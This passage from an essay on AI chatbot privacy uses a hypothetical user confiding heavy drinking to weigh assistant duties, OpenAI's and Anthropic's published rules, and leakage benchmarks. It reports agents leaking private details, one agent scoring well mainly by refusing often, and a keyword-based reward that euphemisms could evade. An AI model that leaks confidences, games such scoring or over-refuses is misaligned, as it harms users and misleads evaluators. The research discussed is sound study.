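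Some techniques clearly fail that test. Cao and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. An assistant can give good advice about alcohol without pretending to have had a bad week itself. It also doesn't need to say "this stays between us", which is usually false and encourages people to say more. Register and colleagues point out that companies may design chatbots to encourage trust, and call the result "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Many of Cao's interviewees wanted to control when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, which seems reasonable to offer.

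Third, an assistant should use a fact only for the purpose for which someone shared it, though this rule should not be applied too strictly. If Ana asks next month which painkiller to take, she would surely want the chatbot to consider her drinking, even though she mentioned it for another reason, because the purpose is still her health. The chatbot should not consider her drinking when it chooses advertisements for her or helps her apply for a job, because those are different purposes.

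Fourth, it should let her see and delete what it remembers, and should not say it has forgotten something when a copy may remain. But if a chatbot remembers nothing, she has to tell the whole story again on Thursday, and each telling may leave another record. It would be better to ask her whether to remember the drinking.

People who are not present also need some protection. Suppose Ana tells an assistant that her sister takes antidepressants. Chiu and Foote draw on a theory in which someone who hears a secret becomes its co-owner and has to work out with the original owner who else may know. Ana's sister made her a co-owner, and Ana has now added the company that runs the assistant without asking. This should be allowed, since nobody can get advice about their family without mentioning them. The assistant can use the detail to help Ana, but it should not build a record of her sister or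 mention the antidepressants when Ana asks it to plan a family party.

Finally, an assistant should decline to profile individuals. If a man asks for everything it can find about his neighbour, he will read the result, so a person is still observing the neighbour even though the assistant gathered the information. There are good reasons to look someone up, such as checking whether a builder has a licence. The assistant can answer that question without adding the builder's home address or details of his divorce.

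The last column of the table covers cases like B, where a program processes Ana's message and deletes it, and E, where software acts on the message but nobody reads it.

| Duty | If a person may see the information | If only software ever has it |
|---|---|---|
| Be truthful about readers | Every account | Every account, if only because of honesty |
| Ask only for what the task needs | Every account | Contextual integrity; semantic understanding, if the assistant understands; control, if it got round the user's own choice |
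| Keep facts to their purpose | Every account | Contextual integrity and non-domination; control, if it covers use by machines |
| Forget on request | Every account, though human-only access sees only a risk | Control and non-domination |
| Keep absent people's details out of other tasks | Every account | Contextual integrity and control |
| Decline to profile individuals | Every account | Contextual integrity, control and non-domination |

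Someone who thinks that only a person can take away privacy has little privacy-based reason to accept most of the duties in the last column, though she could still accept them to prevent harm. The middle column usually applies, because few companies can promise that no person will ever see a conversation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 reorganises the guidance around five values. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, describes a new section on memory and context. GPT should not use or mention something "merely because it is available". It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not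 treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It must not claim that something is gone from its memory unless it knows that it is, and it should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used a person's information.

The new section also requires contextual integrity by name. In its example, a user tells GPT that she is pregnant and later asks for a draft to send to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

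Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that complaint. A harder case would be Ana asking for an email to her manager explaining why she missed two shifts. Mentioning her drinking might get her sick leave or get her sacked. Under the Spec, when something is sensitive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. It could write the email without mentioning her drinking and ask whether she wants to add anything about her health.

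Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's rule on side effects, which include sending sensitive data to a website, is now a user-level default that users can override. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), it was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. In one example, a user who wants to know whether she qualifies for a tax credit gives her income and social security number, and the assistant finds a page that recommends putting both into a web address. The assistant should look for a safer source instead. Letting users override the rule fits a control account of privacy rather well, though a user in a hurry may not realise what she is overriding.

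The 2025 version also required an assistant to work with no more access than it needs. An assistant looking for one receipt should not ask for the whole mailbox if it can search a single folder. The example for information about other people was that an assistant could give out a public official's office telephone number but not their personal number.

Anthropic says it uses a set of principles, which it calls a "constitution", to train Claude to respect privacy. The version it published in January 2026 lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It also gives users some protections that a business using Claude can't switch off. For example, Claude should not help the business collect users' data illegally, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

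Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A rule against false claims of deletion is easy to test, and Ana can complain if a chatbot breaks it. A model that weighs privacy against other values may do better in unforeseen cases, but she will find it harder to predict. She can't rely on either company's document alone. OpenAI admits that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

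### Tests of appropriate sharing

Researchers have tested for several years whether models follow such norms. One task in the ConfAIde benchmark (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) was to write up a meeting without revealing a secret that the other attendees had discussed before one person arrived. Across the benchmark, GPT-4 and ChatGPT revealed private information that people would have kept back, doing so 39 and 57 per cent of the time respectively.

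PrivacyLens, by Shao and colleagues (2024), tested whether models' actions matched their judgments about privacy. The models were fairly good at judging whether sharing something would be appropriate. But when they had to write the email or post, GPT-4 leaked sensitive details in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent, even with instructions to protect privacy. So a chatbot that gives Ana a sensible answer about confidentiality may still put her secret into an email.

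Newer models have the same problem in harder settings. *CI-Work* (2026) gave nine models office tasks with 1,000 pieces of information, half of them essential to the task and half sensitive. Violation rates ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. The models were more careful when sending information in some directions than in others, which suggests a rough grasp of who ranks above whom and who is outside the company. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 date from early 2025, and GPT-5.2 wrote and marked the test, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap between the two models.

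*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer for their user. Its most useful measure is "engaged leakage", which counts leaks only among the tasks an agent accepts. If an agent refuses 60 per cent of tasks and leaks in half of the rest, its overall leakage is 20 per cent, but a user whose task it accepts has a 50 per cent chance of a leak.

On this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well as its overall figure suggested. It refused 1.7 per cent of tasks and leaked in 14 per cent of those it took on. GPT-5.4's overall leakage was fairly low mainly because it refused often. Among agents that completed more than three-quarters of their tasks, leakage on the tasks they took on differed by as much as 84 percentage points, so a user can't tell from an agent's competence how often it leaks. If anything, the agents that completed more tasks leaked more (a correlation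 of 0.49), though with 15 agents this could be chance.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that 12 agents protected explicit identifiers and credentials far better than information about someone's circumstances and behaviour. Such an agent would probably keep Ana's password safe, but might mention that she has been looking up withdrawal symptoms at two in the morning. Filters that remove names can also let this kind of information through.

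A filter that looks only at a message's content can't determine whether the message is appropriate to send, because the same fact may be fine for one recipient and wrong for another. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studies how information leaks between agents working on a task together, notes that models can also share too little to get the task done.

The newest of these tests, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), measures both mistakes. Two language models talk, and one tries to get private information from the other. The test sorts requests into four types, based on whether the situation calls for the information and whether the asker has a legitimate role. The table applies these types to Ana, whose assistant knows about her drinking.

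| Type | Does the situation call for it? | Does the asker have the right role? | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | No | No | A hotel asks while changing her booking | Withhold |
| II | No | Only in another setting | Her doctor asks while arranging a tennis match | Withhold |
| III | Yes | No | Another patient asks while comparing treatments | Withhold |
| IV | Yes | Yes | Her doctor asks before prescribing a sedative | Share |

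An assistant that refused everything would get three of the four types right. But the doctor would then prescribe a sedative without knowing about the alcohol, and the combination can kill. A test that rewards only refusal could therefore make assistants more dangerous even though they appear safer.

### Rewarding a model for sharing the right things

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that rewards a model for sharing the details a task needs and withholding private ones. They generated about 700 artificial examples, each with a task, details the task needed and details the model should withhold. The model first reasoned in writing about the setting and what was appropriate to share, then did the task. Its score rose with the proportion of needed details it included and fell with the proportion of private ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make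 high-scoring answers more likely.

For instance, if Ana's assistant were booking a doctor's appointment for her, it would gain points for giving her date of birth and the reason for the visit, and lose points for adding that she is afraid of losing her job. An empty message would neither gain nor lose points, so the assistant could not get a high score by saying nothing.

The trained models disclosed less information that they should have kept private, and they remained about as good at their tasks. They also improved on PrivacyLens, a benchmark they had not been trained on. This is encouraging because 700 training examples can't cover every setting, so the models must have learned something more general.

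The scoring checks for particular words, though, so a model could avoid "alcohol" and still write that Ana "has been having difficult evenings", a hint her manager might well understand. The examples also come with a right answer, but people don't yet agree on the right answer for a confession typed to a chatbot.

### Should the assistant warn Ana before she confides?

Ana is more likely to get useful advice if she says what is wrong, and a warning might stop her from doing so. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people like her are about to confide in a chatbot and that reviewers will read one conversation in a hundred. A notice that staff may read the chat makes 50 of the 1,000 people leave, including some who may have nobody else to ask. Reviewers would have read an average of 0.5 conversations from those 50 people, so the notice keeps 50 people from getting advice to spare less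 than one of them, on average, an unwanted reader.

A warning about data policy can also feel like a rebuff to someone who has just admitted for the first time that she drinks too much. If every conversation began with such a warning, people would soon click it away, as they do with cookie notices.

But the calculation omits the 950 people who stay. They now know that someone may read what they type, so they can leave out the name of their town or switch off the use of their chats for training. Someone will read the chats of about ten of them, but they will have accepted that risk. Without the notice, they would have confided in the false belief that no one would read their chats, and those who found out later might never trust such a service again. Human therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, although this must put some clients off.

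Users should also decide for themselves what to confide. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec about people who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. GPT can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A company makes that mistake if it keeps quiet because Ana would be better off confiding, and an assistant makes it if it refuses to hear about her drinking in order to protect her privacy.

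It is unclear how many people a notice would put off. The surveys with sealed envelopes suggest that a calm notice might deter few people, though the researcher Eric So expects worries about a human reader to put customers off. A company could find out by testing several wordings and comparing how many people continue after reading each one.

On balance, Ana should get the warning, but it should be short and should not delay urgent help. Ideally, it should appear beside the text box, where she can see it before she types. The assistant can then repeat it in a sentence or two once it has begun to answer her. But if her message shows she thinks nobody can read the chat, the assistant should correct that first. If she describes an emergency, the assistant should give safety advice first, as long as it doesn't claim in the meantime that the chat is secret.

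The company can also make the choice easier by keeping conversations about health out of quality review. The notice could then tell her that a person would read hers only for a few stated reasons, such as a threat to someone's life, which would be much less off-putting than "our staff may read your chats". If nobody could read the conversation at all, telling her so would encourage her to speak.

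### Should the assistant alert someone to danger?

Suppose Ana is a pharmacist, and she adds that she has drunk half a bottle of vodka and her shift starts in an hour. She might give a patient the wrong medicine.

A friend who heard this would feel obliged to act. Therapists may even have a legal duty to, since California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The patients at Ana's pharmacy have as much at stake whether she confides in a person or a program. If assistants never alerted anyone, people who planned to hurt others could confide in an intelligent listener without any risk that it would report them.

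One argument against sending an alert is that it reduces Ana's privacy. If only a person's reading counts as observation, she loses no privacy until the alert gives her a first observer. If the chatbot already counts, the alert adds another observer, who may be able to end her career. A chatbot also can't smell alcohol or hear slurred speech, and the message might come from a novelist, or from a husband who has borrowed Ana's account to get her into trouble. A therapist who is too quick to send an alert affects a few dozen clients, but the same fault in a popular model affects millions of people.

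Alerts may also stop people from mentioning danger. A chatbot can try to talk Ana out of going to work if she mentions the vodka. But if she expects it to report her, she will probably ask for a hangover cure instead, and her patients will be no safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic take similar positions on whether a model should act on its own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says an assistant must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. It can advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague unprompted. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious.

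OpenAI leaves any referral to the police to its separate safety review, rather than to the assistant. This division seems right, provided that the assistant is honest about it. A company can set one threshold for its monitoring, check how often it is wrong and answer for the results, while an assistant that decided for itself might email Ana's employer. The difference may still seem slight to Ana, since somebody reads her message either way. If the assistant told her "I won't report you", that would be true of the model but would mislead her, because the safety review could still refer her to the police.

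Having a person read someone's messages is easiest to justify when someone faces serious and immediate physical harm, and nothing less intrusive is likely to prevent it. Ana's vodka message might meet that standard, but her original message, that she drinks too much and fears for her job, falls far short of it. The assistant should first urge her not to drive or work, and offer to write a text saying she is ill, which is true and needn't mention drink. If she agrees, her patients are safe and nobody has learned her secret. If she insists on going in, the company's system could reasonably pass the relevant messages to a trained reviewer, without the months of conversation around them. I would not want the alert to go straight to her employer. The company should also tell her about the alert, unless that would increase the danger.

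The decision is harder when only Ana is in danger. Some people think that saving a life always justifies calling for help, while others think that an adult who can still make her own decisions may refuse it. An assistant can often avoid choosing between these views by offering to bring in someone she picks, such as her sister. Her sister would then observe her too, but at Ana's request. If she has taken an overdose and stops answering, she can no longer choose, and the case for an alert is much stronger.

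### A reply to Ana

For her original message, a good reply from a chatbot whose staff may read some conversations might run like this:

> That can't have been easy to write. Many people do manage to cut down or stop, and there are treatments that help. If you drink heavily every day, it's important not to stop suddenly, because withdrawal can be dangerous. About how much do you drink on a normal day, and do you get shaky or sweaty when you go without? If you have a fit, become confused or see things that aren't there, you need an ambulance. You don't need to tell me your name or where you work. I can't promise that this chat is secret, because company staff can read some conversations, but you can limit that in the settings. A doctor can help you in confidence, and I can help you work out what to say. We can also talk about your job whenever you like.

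The reply is warm, but the AI doesn't claim to have feelings or a drinking history. The answers to its two questions affect what is safe for her to do next. The AI mentions the possible reader after the advice that could save her life, but before she gives any more details. The reply could be shorter, and someone who wanted only to be heard might find it too practical.

Her answers should change what the assistant does. If she drinks a bottle of spirits a day and shakes every morning, it should urge her to see a doctor before she cuts down. If she asks whether it will remember this, it should explain what it stores and let her decide. If she asks the next day for help with an email to her manager, the draft should not mention her drinking unless she asks.
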